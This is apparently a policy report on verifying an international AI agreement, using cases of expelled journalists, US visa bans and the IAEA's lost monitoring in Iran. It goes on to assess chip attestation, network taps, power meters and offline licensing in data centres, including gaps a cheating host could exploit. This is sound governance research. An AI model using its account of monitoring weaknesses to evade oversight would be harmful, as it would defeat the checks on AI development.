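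In AI inspections, monitoring by the inspected state affects interviews more than hardware counts. An escort does not change the number of chips in a rack, so a monitored visit to a data centre can still produce a useful count if the inspectors see every rack. But an engineer who has to say whether last month's logs are genuine while a manager listens is in the same position as the textile worker.

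### Journalists in China and Russia

China expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters in February 2020 over the headline of an opinion article. In early March the United States cut the number of Chinese citizens who could work for five Chinese state media organisations in America from about 160 to 100. Two weeks later China expelled at least 13 American journalists working for The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and barred them from reporting in Hong Kong and Macau. Several Chinese assistants at American news organisations also lost their jobs on official orders.

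The episode weakens the idea that reciprocity protects inspectors. Each government had journalists on the other's territory and could expect retaliation, yet both went ahead, and each described its actions as a response to the other's. Reciprocity deters expulsions only if a government values keeping its own people abroad more than it dislikes having the other side's people on its territory. At Votkinsk, where American inspectors watched a Soviet missile factory, both sides wanted to keep the arrangement. China probably had less to lose from the departure of a few state-media employees than from another New York Times investigation.

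Some expelled reporters kept covering China from abroad, partly with satellite images, but their Chinese colleagues could not leave so easily. Police in Beijing detained Haze Fan, a Chinese citizen who worked for Bloomberg, in December 2020 on suspicion of endangering national security, and held her for more than a year.

Russia went further than expulsion with Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter for The Wall Street Journal whom the Russian foreign ministry had accredited. Security officers arrested him in Yekaterinburg in March 2023. Prosecutors alleged that he was gathering secrets about a tank manufacturer for the CIA, which he, his newspaper and the American government denied. They published no evidence. After a closed trial, a court sentenced him to 16 years in July 2024. Less than two weeks later, Russia released him in a prisoner exchange that brought home Vadim Krasikov, a Russian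 who had murdered a Chechen exile in Berlin.

Gershkovich's accreditation did not protect him, and his nationality made him valuable in a prisoner exchange. His case is an exception to the rule that a host expels foreigners and jails its own citizens. A government that wants someone back from a foreign prison has a reason to arrest foreigners, and a well-known AI evaluator from an American or Chinese lab would be an attractive target.

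The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 361 journalists in custody worldwide on 1 December 2024, including 50 in China and 30 in Russia. The great majority had been working in their own countries.

A state can also put pressure on foreign journalists without arresting them, by giving them short visas. Anyone who must keep renewing a visa has a reason to avoid offending the government that issues it. The US Department of Homeland Security drastically shortened visas for foreign journalists, students and researchers, until a federal judge struck the rule down on 16 November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Judge thrashes DHS' 'arbitrary and capricious' gambit* (2026).

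### The American visa bans

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. It relied on a security provision of immigration law, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The policy covers people who demand that American platforms adopt worldwide rules on what users may post. In December 2025 the department applied it to five Europeans, according to DW: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the US-based Center for Countering Digital Hate.

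Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the five had led organised efforts to coerce American platforms into punishing American viewpoints, which he called "extraterritorial censorship", according to Fortune (2025). This argument has some force against Breton, who as a commissioner had legal power over American companies and used it to press them. It is much weaker against the others, who publish research and campaign but cannot fine anyone.

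A federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, drew much the same distinction. In March 2026 two legal organisations sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms. On 14 July Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He wrote that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation", and not because they held any foreign government's power, as Raymond reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the organisations that sued, says in *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) that the court found the policy probably violates the constitutional protection of free speech. According to the docket in the Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the court confirmed on 4 November that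 the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph.

By contrast, a court dismissed Ahmed's own suit. He lives in Washington as a permanent resident, so the ban threatened him with detention and deportation. A judge blocked his detention in December 2025, but on 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, ruled that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction, although she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action". Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, reported that she kept the order against detaining him in force for five more business days so that he could appeal. His organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it had asked her to extend the order.

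Seven weeks before Preska's decision, the federal appeals court in New York ordered the dismissal of a similar suit by Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist and permanent resident. It held that he should have brought his challenge in immigration court (Sundaram, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*). A foreign researcher in the United States can therefore have a strong constitutional argument and still struggle to get a judge to hear it before an arrest.

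The United States has not treated these five as China treated Mintz's employees or as Russia treated Gershkovich. Its judges published their objections, and one stopped the policy. But an AI agreement needs outsiders who will criticise American companies, and Washington has shown that it may exclude people for doing so. Ahmed's organisation already does a form of AI evaluation. Earlier in 2026 it reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. If a European regulator ordered an American lab to change a model after a failed safety test, the State Department would see that regulator much as it saw Breton.

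### Why investigators leave before anyone convicts them

A former Mintz employee, whose job was mostly to translate Chinese press reports, told the Financial Times, "You don't know where the red line is." Harris Sliwoski's *Chinese Government Raids and Shuts Down a Well-Known American Business*, a law firm's commentary on the raid, argued that the uncertainty was deliberate and would keep companies well away from the line. The motive is hard to prove, but an undefined ban on data "related to national security interests" discourages lawful work as well as prohibited work, even if the host enforces it only occasionally. A clear ban on collecting military procurement data, for example, would leave everything else open.

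The harm falls mainly on people who live in the country. Mintz's head of Asia was outside China during the raid, while his five Chinese colleagues in Beijing were held for months or years. In the Capvision broadcasts, Chinese experts faced criminal charges, but the foreign clients who had questioned them were not named. Residence seems to matter at least as much as nationality. Humphrey and Yu lived in Shanghai, and the American ban that keeps Breton out of the United States could separate Ahmed from his home, his American wife and their child.

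Clients react before a court rules. The Harris Sliwoski commentary mentioned emails from worried clients within hours of the first reports about Mintz, including one from a company that wanted a legal assessment of its China business as soon as possible. A law firm that sells such assessments benefits from alarm, but the commercial reasoning is sound, because the fee for a background check doesn't cover the risk. Mintz earned 5.34 million yuan from the 37 investigations, then faced a fine of twice that, lost its office and spent up to two years trying to free its staff. In the American case, the researchers' lawyers say some researchers cut back their work or withdrew from public advocacy because of the visa policy. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, though Boasberg found the underlying fear reasonable.

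Private verification of an AI agreement could therefore collapse without any formal refusal. When a host bars treaty inspectors, other governments can see the refusal and identify it as one. But if the host arrests two employees of an auditing firm on a charge that sounds unrelated, the firm's competitors may decline the next contract for business reasons, and the host can truthfully say that it never closed a site.

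### What AI auditors can do from abroad

An AI auditor working inside China would risk each of the charges above by doing routine work. Property and electricity records that show who runs a warehouse full of chips resemble the records Humphrey was imprisoned for obtaining. A survey of data centre operators resembles Mintz's unapproved investigations, and a call to an engineer about a training run is the kind of call Capvision sold. An auditor should therefore do as much as possible from outside the country, but some tasks can only be done inside it.

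| Task | Possible from abroad? | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Question a released model | Yes | The company blocks the auditor's accounts |
| Test a model whose weights are public | Yes | Nothing, once the auditor has a copy |
| Test an unreleased model over a remote link | Yes, while the link is open | The company or the host closes the link |
| Review training records and safety reports | Yes, if the company sends them | A ban on exporting the data |
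| Interview current employees by phone | Yes, but only the auditor is safe | Secrecy and espionage laws |
| Count chips and match logs to machines | No | Refusal of entry, or arrest |

Testing models is the easiest of these tasks to do from abroad. If an agreement requires developers to pass certain safety tests before release, a laboratory in a third country can repeat the tests on the released version and publish the results. It cannot tell whether the company runs a more capable version internally. The laboratory can test an unreleased model remotely, but it relies on the company to provide access to the right one. The company could supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. That would help show later whether two models were the same, if someone trustworthy had checked that the fingerprint belonged to the model being tested.

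None of this helps much in verifying how much computing a country uses. Remote testing mainly addresses one of the four ways to cheat described earlier, a declared model that breaks the rules. It can also occasionally expose a false declaration, if a model is far more capable than its reported training would explain. It reveals almost nothing about hidden use of a known cluster or about undeclared clusters. A regime left with only remote testing would therefore catch only careless violators.

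Han's case shows that interviewing employees by telephone instead of visiting protects the auditor but not the employee, whom the host can still prosecute using the call record as evidence. An auditor should not ask current employees for anything that the host has not expressly allowed them to disclose.

Negotiators can reduce these risks by having each party pass a law that lists what accredited auditors may ask for and what employees may tell them. The law should exempt those exchanges from the rules on espionage, state secrets, surveys and personal data, and from visa bans like the American one. The exemption should still cover anything said or collected while it was in force, even if the state later leaves the agreement. A determined government could ignore such a law, as governments have ignored immunity, but Humphrey and the Mintz employees had no such law to cite.

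The inspectorate should also choose and pay the auditors, so that an AI company cannot choose a lenient one as factories can. Besides "compliant" and "not compliant", auditors should be able to report "unable to determine". They should have to do so within a fixed number of days, and list what was missing, if they could not speak to staff alone or see all the racks. Three of the organisations that left Xinjiang had conducted or commissioned audits there before they told a newspaper they would stop. If they had been required to give notice, their clients would have learned sooner which of the earlier certificates to disregard.

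## What the nuclear inspectors lost in Iran, 2021 to 2026

Over five years, Iran withheld the IAEA's recordings, removed cameras and rejected some of its best inspectors, but never expelled the agency outright. Armed attacks then halted all inspections in June 2025 and again in February 2026. The agency's quarterly reports on Iran show unusually clearly what a verifier can still know after each loss.

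Inspectors in Iran worked under two sets of rules. A safeguards agreement in force since 1974 requires Iran to account for its nuclear material and let the IAEA check the account. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept much more inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It began applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go beyond declared nuclear sites, and allowed monitoring of the workshops that make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235. Power reactors need uranium with a few percent U-235, while bombs need around 90 percent.

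The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a senior nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions relief came by late February.

### The recordings Iran kept

Just before the deadline, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a compromise in Tehran. The agency's cameras would keep running for three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them otherwise. The arrangement was meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are, so that a later check could start from a known baseline. The two sides extended it by a month and then let it lapse. In September 2021 they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and change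 the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under joint seals.

By then the record already had a gap. In June 2021 saboteurs had attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and Iran had taken down the four cameras there. One was in pieces, and its recordings were missing. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, an idea the agency rejected. Iran did not agree to replacements until December.

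Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under the 1974 agreement, so they knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared. But they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where they went. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, concluded that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving centrifuges to undeclared plants.

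In June 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other devices installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, but left in place about 40 cameras covered by its older safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency had three or four weeks before it could no longer reconstruct the record. Some cameras were reinstalled in 2023, but Iran again kept the recordings. By May 2025 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge on centrifuge production, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

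Inspectors can't use recordings that the host controls until the host releases them. A joint seal can reveal that someone has opened a box, but it can't force the host to hand the box over. Holding the recordings also let Iran offer the agency's own past observations as a concession. A verifier should insist that monitoring equipment, including devices in AI data centres, send copies of its recordings out of the country as it makes them. If the host then cuts the connection, the verifier still has the data already sent.

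### Which inspectors, and how Iran treated them

Inspectors on site noticed things that the remaining cameras did not show. On an unannounced visit in January 2023 to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. To recognize the change, they had to know how the pipework should look. Samples from the plant also contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared nothing above 60 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the agency later said it had no further questions about the particles.

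That September, after Western governments had criticised it at the Board, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Grossi estimated that they made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The 1974 agreement allowed Iran to do this. The agency could still inspect, but it had fewer people able to notice what the Fordow team had noticed.

Iran rejected two more inspectors in August 2025 because, after inspecting Fordow that May, they had taken a few pages of a design questionnaire back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the plant. The IAEA returned the pages within two weeks and expressed regret. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it called Iran's decision unjustified because the incident involved no breach of confidentiality. It also stressed that nothing in the pages compromised the plant's security. But the pages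 described part of the interior, and the United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the IAEA returned them. Nothing suggests that the pages helped the attack, though it is easy to see why Iran objected.

Iranian officials also put personal pressure on inspectors. In October 2019 guards at Natanz, the largest enrichment site, stopped an inspector after a detector indicated traces of explosives. Iran took her travel documents, briefly kept her from leaving the country and cancelled her accreditation. The agency disputed Iran's account and called the restriction on her departure unacceptable. After the strikes of June 2025, the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi to be tried and executed as an Israeli spy. Australia, speaking for several countries, told the Board that threats against the Director General or his staff were entirely unacceptable. Iran does not appear to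 have imprisoned any IAEA inspector in these years, but it had little need to, because it could remove an inspector by writing to the agency.

### Two wars and a partial return

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

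With Iran's agreement, the agency halted its inspections because of the bombing, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. After the bombing stopped, the inspectors were kept out by a law that Iran enacted on 2 July. The law suspended cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock, for 13 June, was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent material. Grossi has said that this material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The baseline was good, but on the first day of the war Iran's foreign minister, Abbas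 Araghchi, wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer, and Iran declared none.

Grossi and Araghchi signed an understanding in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and their uranium. UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo understanding (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran never delivered the promised report.

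The resolution fits a pattern of Iran retaliating when it is criticized. Iran removed cameras after the Board criticized it in 2022 and rejected inspectors after Western governments did so in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, when the Board passed another resolution in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Governments on the Board made the accusation each time, and inspectors often lost access as a result. An AI inspectorate governed by states would have the same problem.

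Inspectors kept some access after the Cairo agreement ended, and by late February 2026 they had been to every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency could confirm that, as of late December, two facilities in Tehran were not extracting plutonium from used fuel. It could confirm nothing about the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had visited 12 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, but none where the missing uranium had been, so the share of sites open to inspection is a poor measure of how much inspectors can detect.

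The agency dated that report 27 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for the second time.

### What the agency knew by November 2026

Since then Iran has let inspectors into one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in June and September. The table shows how old the agency's direct knowledge was when it reported to its member states on 13 November 2026.

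| Item | Last check by inspectors | Age of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | 2 months |
| Karaj waste store | February 2026 | 9 months |
| Shielded rooms in Tehran where Iran could extract plutonium | December 2025 | Almost 11 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | June 2025 | 17 months |
| Unfinished reactor at Khondab | May 2025 | 18 months |
| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | 5 years 9 months |
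| Isfahan enrichment plant | Never | None |

The agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. In the November report, it wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. The Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, a step that Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

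Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is, what condition it is in or whether it holds uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that diplomats believe the plant lies in a tunnel network under a mountain near Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same view from outside the country. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but gave no location. The agency offered to start with the design papers, in Tehran if Iran preferred, but got no further.

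Grossi said in March that he thought a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was in the same tunnels. In satellite images, the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic at an entrance, but without going in, it could not say what the vehicles were doing there.

### How a baseline decays

Suppose that a store holds 400 kg of enriched uranium when inspectors last weigh it, and that the plant next door can make at most 35 kg a month. If nobody destroys or uses any, then after *t* months without inspection the host has between 400 kg and

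400 + 35*t* kg

After one month the uncertainty is 35 kg, less than the about 44 kg per bomb that Grossi's figures imply. It reaches 70 kg after two months and 595 kg after 17. A one-month goal for checking such material is therefore quite sensible.

A lorry could empty the store in a night, so on the second day of a gap in inspections, inspectors may still know almost exactly how much uranium exists but not where it is.

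The production limit is also only as good as the inspectors' count of centrifuges. If hidden workshops could be adding 2 kg a month of new capacity every month, the upper limit becomes

400 + 35*t* + *t*² kg

which is 1,284 kg after 17 months. When the inspectors return, the host shows them 400 kg. This is what they would see if it had made nothing, and also what they would see if it had hidden 884 kg elsewhere. Weighing the store again cannot distinguish the two. They would have to reconstruct the missing months from operating logs, leftover raw material and wear on the machines, after giving the host 17 months to prepare its story.

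Iran's production since June 2025 has probably been far below such an upper limit. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped. The main uncertainty is where the old stock went, but Davenport thinks some centrifuges probably survived, possibly at the Isfahan plant. The agency can't say how many, because it lost sight of the workshops during the 2021 camera dispute.

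In an AI agreement, a count of chips would become outdated in much the same way, as the host imported or made more. A record of what the chips have been computing would become outdated faster. A large training run on 5,000 chips takes about two months. If the host completed one while inspectors were shut out, they would return to find the same 5,000 chips and no physical product to weigh, as there is with enriched uranium. Negotiators should base the longest tolerable gap in inspections on how long a forbidden run takes, and treat any longer gap as a loss that later visits may not repair.

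### Inspecting a country under attack

In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that nobody could inspect the bombed sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

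Iran also argues that inspection helps its attackers. After the strikes of June 2025, Iranian officials accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel. The Associated Press reported that Iran, in a recent letter, asked the agency to keep its information confidential and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. No public evidence shows that inspectors leaked anything to the attackers, but the United States, which sits on the Board, and Israel, a member of the agency, already receive its quarterly reports on Iran's uranium.

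Grossi replied on 3 February that Iran could not make its duty to cooperate conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeats the agency's position that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The agency also acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, and it offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, which had bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in citing the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented access.

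The agency is right about the law, and danger alone does not explain which sites Iran has let inspectors visit. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site four times in March and April 2026, yet it admitted inspectors there in early June. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent, so an inspection there reveals little that would help anyone plan an air strike. Inspecting the uranium enriched to 60 percent would reveal its location. Iran has reason to hide that location from the United States and Israel whether it wants a bomb or only wants to avoid another air strike. Its refusal to allow that inspection is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it would be in peacetime.

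Negotiators of an AI agreement could address some of this in advance by banning attacks on any site that is open to inspection, so that declaring a site makes it safer. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement for their nuclear installations since 1991. They exchange lists of the installations every January, and did so again after their fighting in May 2025. But a ban may not hold. The IAEA's member states declared long ago that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and this did not stop Israel or the United States from attacking Iran's nuclear sites.

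The agreement should therefore also include the wartime protocol that Eslami asked for. It could give the host a fixed number of days to report what survived, name a safe place to examine records, and reserve the first visits for inspectors from countries outside the conflict. Without one, Grossi had to negotiate these matters with a government that members of his agency had just bombed.

The inspectorate would also have to decide how much to tell member governments. A report that identifies a country's most capable AI cluster would help an air force target it. The inspectorate could keep site details to itself and tell governments only whether it had accounted for all the declared computing, but they would have to trust a judgement they could not check.

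## Leaving monitoring devices in AI data centres

A host that expels inspectors may leave their equipment running, as Iran did with some of the IAEA's cameras. In an AI data centre, the equipment could be a security feature inside the chips, a tap on the cables that connect them, or a meter on their power supply. Each can produce useful evidence while inspectors visit, but a scheme that has to survive an expulsion depends on how much evidence still reaches the inspectorate when nobody can go in to collect it.

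### Security features inside the chip

Remote attestation is a cryptographically signed report that a device sends about its own state, which someone far away can check. Baker and colleagues describe how AI chips could use such reports to document their work:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks the system software and loads it only if an approved party, usually the chipmaker, has signed it.
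2. The software logs the code and data that the chip uses and the results it produces.
3. The chip signs the log with a private key that its owner cannot read or overwrite.
4. The inspectorate checks the signature and compares the log with the owner's declaration.

The log can contain fingerprints of a model's weights, so the weights stay where they are. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

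A valid signature shows that a log is genuine, but the owner could still delete the log of a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues outline system software that would prevent this by making the logging permanent. It would also help if every report included the total number of operations the chip had ever done, like a car's odometer, because a deleted log would then leave a gap in the count. Inspectors who returned after six months could use the totals to work out how much the chips had computed in their absence, though not what they had computed. If the host said it had lost or scrapped a chip, inspectors could assume that the chip had run at full speed the whole time.

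The chipmaker has to build these features in at the factory. Inspectors can collect the chips' reports remotely, but unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors also need to physically examine a random sample for signs of tampering. If the state expelled the inspectors, the reports could keep arriving on schedule, but the inspectorate would have less and less reason to believe them.

Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced some form of Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is sold, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data centre chips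 in 2023 alone. American inspectors would also have to trust the reports a Huawei chip produced about itself, as Chinese inspectors would with an Nvidia chip.

### Taps on the network between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic, and a separate computer checks whether the sample fits the declared work. If a company says its cluster is answering customers' questions, but the chips are exchanging the large updates typical of training, the declaration is probably false. Inspectors don't have to trust the AI chip, and engineers can add some versions of the tap to existing data centres. The check works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key.

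A tap between server racks misses what happens inside each rack. To see everything, engineers would have to redesign the hardware that connects individual chips, much of which is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a related design that puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

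The host will worry that a tap is a spying device, because model weights and private data pass through it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, and that the host scan every device and take some apart. The host could also restrict what the devices send out, in many cases by keeping them off the internet. That would make the tap safe for the host, but nearly useless to an inspectorate whose staff can no longer visit, because the records would stay with the host, as the camera recordings did in Iran.

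Copying all the raw traffic abroad would solve that problem, but no AI company would agree to it. A short daily message might be acceptable. It could contain the tap's result (consistent or inconsistent with the declaration), the total traffic, and a fingerprint of the day's full log, all in about a hundred bytes. The host's engineers could check that each message had the agreed length and format before forwarding it. The full log would stay in the country. If inspectors later got it back, they could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered or replaced it, though the host could still destroy it.

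### Power meters and repeated work

Physical sensors measure a chip's electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The inspectorate uses the readings to estimate how much the chips computed, then subtracts the work the owner declared. Baker and colleagues list several signs of hidden work: declared jobs take longer than they should, the site uses more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings doesn't match those jobs.

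At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent error in the estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Over two months, those chips could complete a training run of about 10^25 operations. Fitting a sensor to every chip would narrow the margin of error, but would require making and installing millions of sensors.

Subtracting declared work makes sense only if the company did that work, so the inspectorate has to repeat some of it. The company saves its model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a segment between two saved versions, run the same code on the same data, and check that the result is approximately the same. If a run has 1,000 segments and the company has falsified 50, inspectors who repeat 60 at random have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one false segment. To keep up with a 5,000-chip run, they would need about 300 chips of the same kind. A company might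 still be able to construct segments that pass without having trained the model as it claimed, and researchers have not fully solved this problem.

These chips would sit in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectorate supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the host controls the space around them and everything that leaves it. The cluster needs inspectors on site, so it would stop working as soon as the host expelled them. The power meters could keep sending readings abroad showing that the site was busy, but without the cluster nobody could check the company's account of what it was doing.

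| | Chip features | Network taps | Power sensors with repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs them | Chipmaker, at the factory | Engineers on site, after both sides vet the design | Engineers on site; inspectors bring the trusted cluster |
| Who services them | Owner, with inspectors checking samples for tampering | Host's staff under supervision, with inspectors examining samples | Inspectors, who also run the trusted cluster |
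| Where the data is | On the chip, with signed reports abroad | On site, perhaps with short messages abroad | Readings on site or abroad; models and training data on site |
| What silence shows | The chip is off, broken or disconnected | Nothing, if the tap never had an outside link | Someone has cut the link, or the site has lost power |
| Main obstacle | Security against a state | Access to traffic between individual chips | Accuracy, and false records of training |

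None of these systems is ready to verify an agreement between rival powers. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and in July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved problems for all three kinds. Engineers may have made faster progress since then than either group expected. But a state determined to cheat will look for flaws that ordinary customers never encounter, so even a working prototype would need long adversarial testing.

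### What a device does when contact ends

A monitoring device may stop reporting because the host has blocked it or because something has broken. If 100,000 devices each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, about three will fail on an ordinary day. If 5,000 stop reporting within the same hour, they have not all broken by chance, but the cause could still be a power cut or a damaged cable. An agreement should therefore require a second communication route, such as a satellite link, and give the host a short deadline to restore contact. If the host misses the deadline, the inspectorate knows that the host is blocking the reports, but not whether it is training a forbidden model.

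Designers can plan for lost contact in three ways. A device can store its records locally, which leaves them with the host, or send them to the inspectorate, which then has everything up to the last message but nothing afterwards. The third option, which engineers call offline licensing, is a chip that stops working unless the inspectorate renews its permission. This limits what the host can do after expelling inspectors, although the inspectorate still can't see what it does.

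If a host has *N* chips and each has at most *L* days of permission left, the most work it can do after an expulsion is

*N* × *L* chip-days

The training run in the earlier example took about 290,000 chip-days. With 5,000 chips and 14-day permits, a host could use 70,000 chip-days before the permits expired, roughly a quarter of the run. With 50,000 chips it could use 700,000, enough for more than two such runs. To hold the larger fleet to a quarter of a run, the inspectorate would have to renew permission about every day and a half. A higher limit on training would allow longer permits, but the more chips a country has, the more its ordinary computing would still depend on renewals arriving on time.

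Offline licensing shifts leverage to the inspecting party because, after a cutoff, the host has to act rather than other governments. A host that cuts off a reporting device loses nothing until other governments agree on a penalty, which they may never do. With offline licensing, the host's chips stop within days of a cutoff, and it has to negotiate to get them running again.

Chips that stop working unless their authorisation is renewed are also dangerous to a host that is keeping the agreement. A rival could withhold renewals during a trade dispute or just before a war. Anyone who holds or steals the signing key can stop every chip, as can anyone who destroys the means of renewal. A government that expects to need its data centres in a crisis therefore has good reason to refuse to buy such chips. If it makes its own instead, the inspectorate loses both the chips' reports and the ability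 to shut them down.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For example, if any two of five keyholders could renew a permit, the chips would stop only if four refused. This would protect the host from a single hostile government, but a host with two reliable allies among the keyholders would have little to fear if it cheated. In another version, the host's own chips would issue the permits while the inspectorate monitored how many they issued. This would remove the danger of blackmail, but after an expulsion the host could keep issuing permits unmonitored.

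A better compromise may be to restrict the chips when permission lapses instead of stopping them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a limit under which 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. A single group of 128 chips would need more than six years to do 290,000 chip-days of work. If a lapsed permit triggered this limit, hospitals and businesses would keep their AI services during a dispute, while large-scale training would become very difficult. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken the limit, so the inspectorate would have to test it regularly. The limit also has to be built into tamper-proof hardware, because the host could change the cabling once the inspectors had gone.

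### China's complaint and the American chip bills

China has already objected to chips it suspected of having such functions. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shut-down functions in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that they should not have kill switches either, because hackers would exploit them. In the following weeks Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, although Beijing also had commercial reasons to favour Chinese chips.

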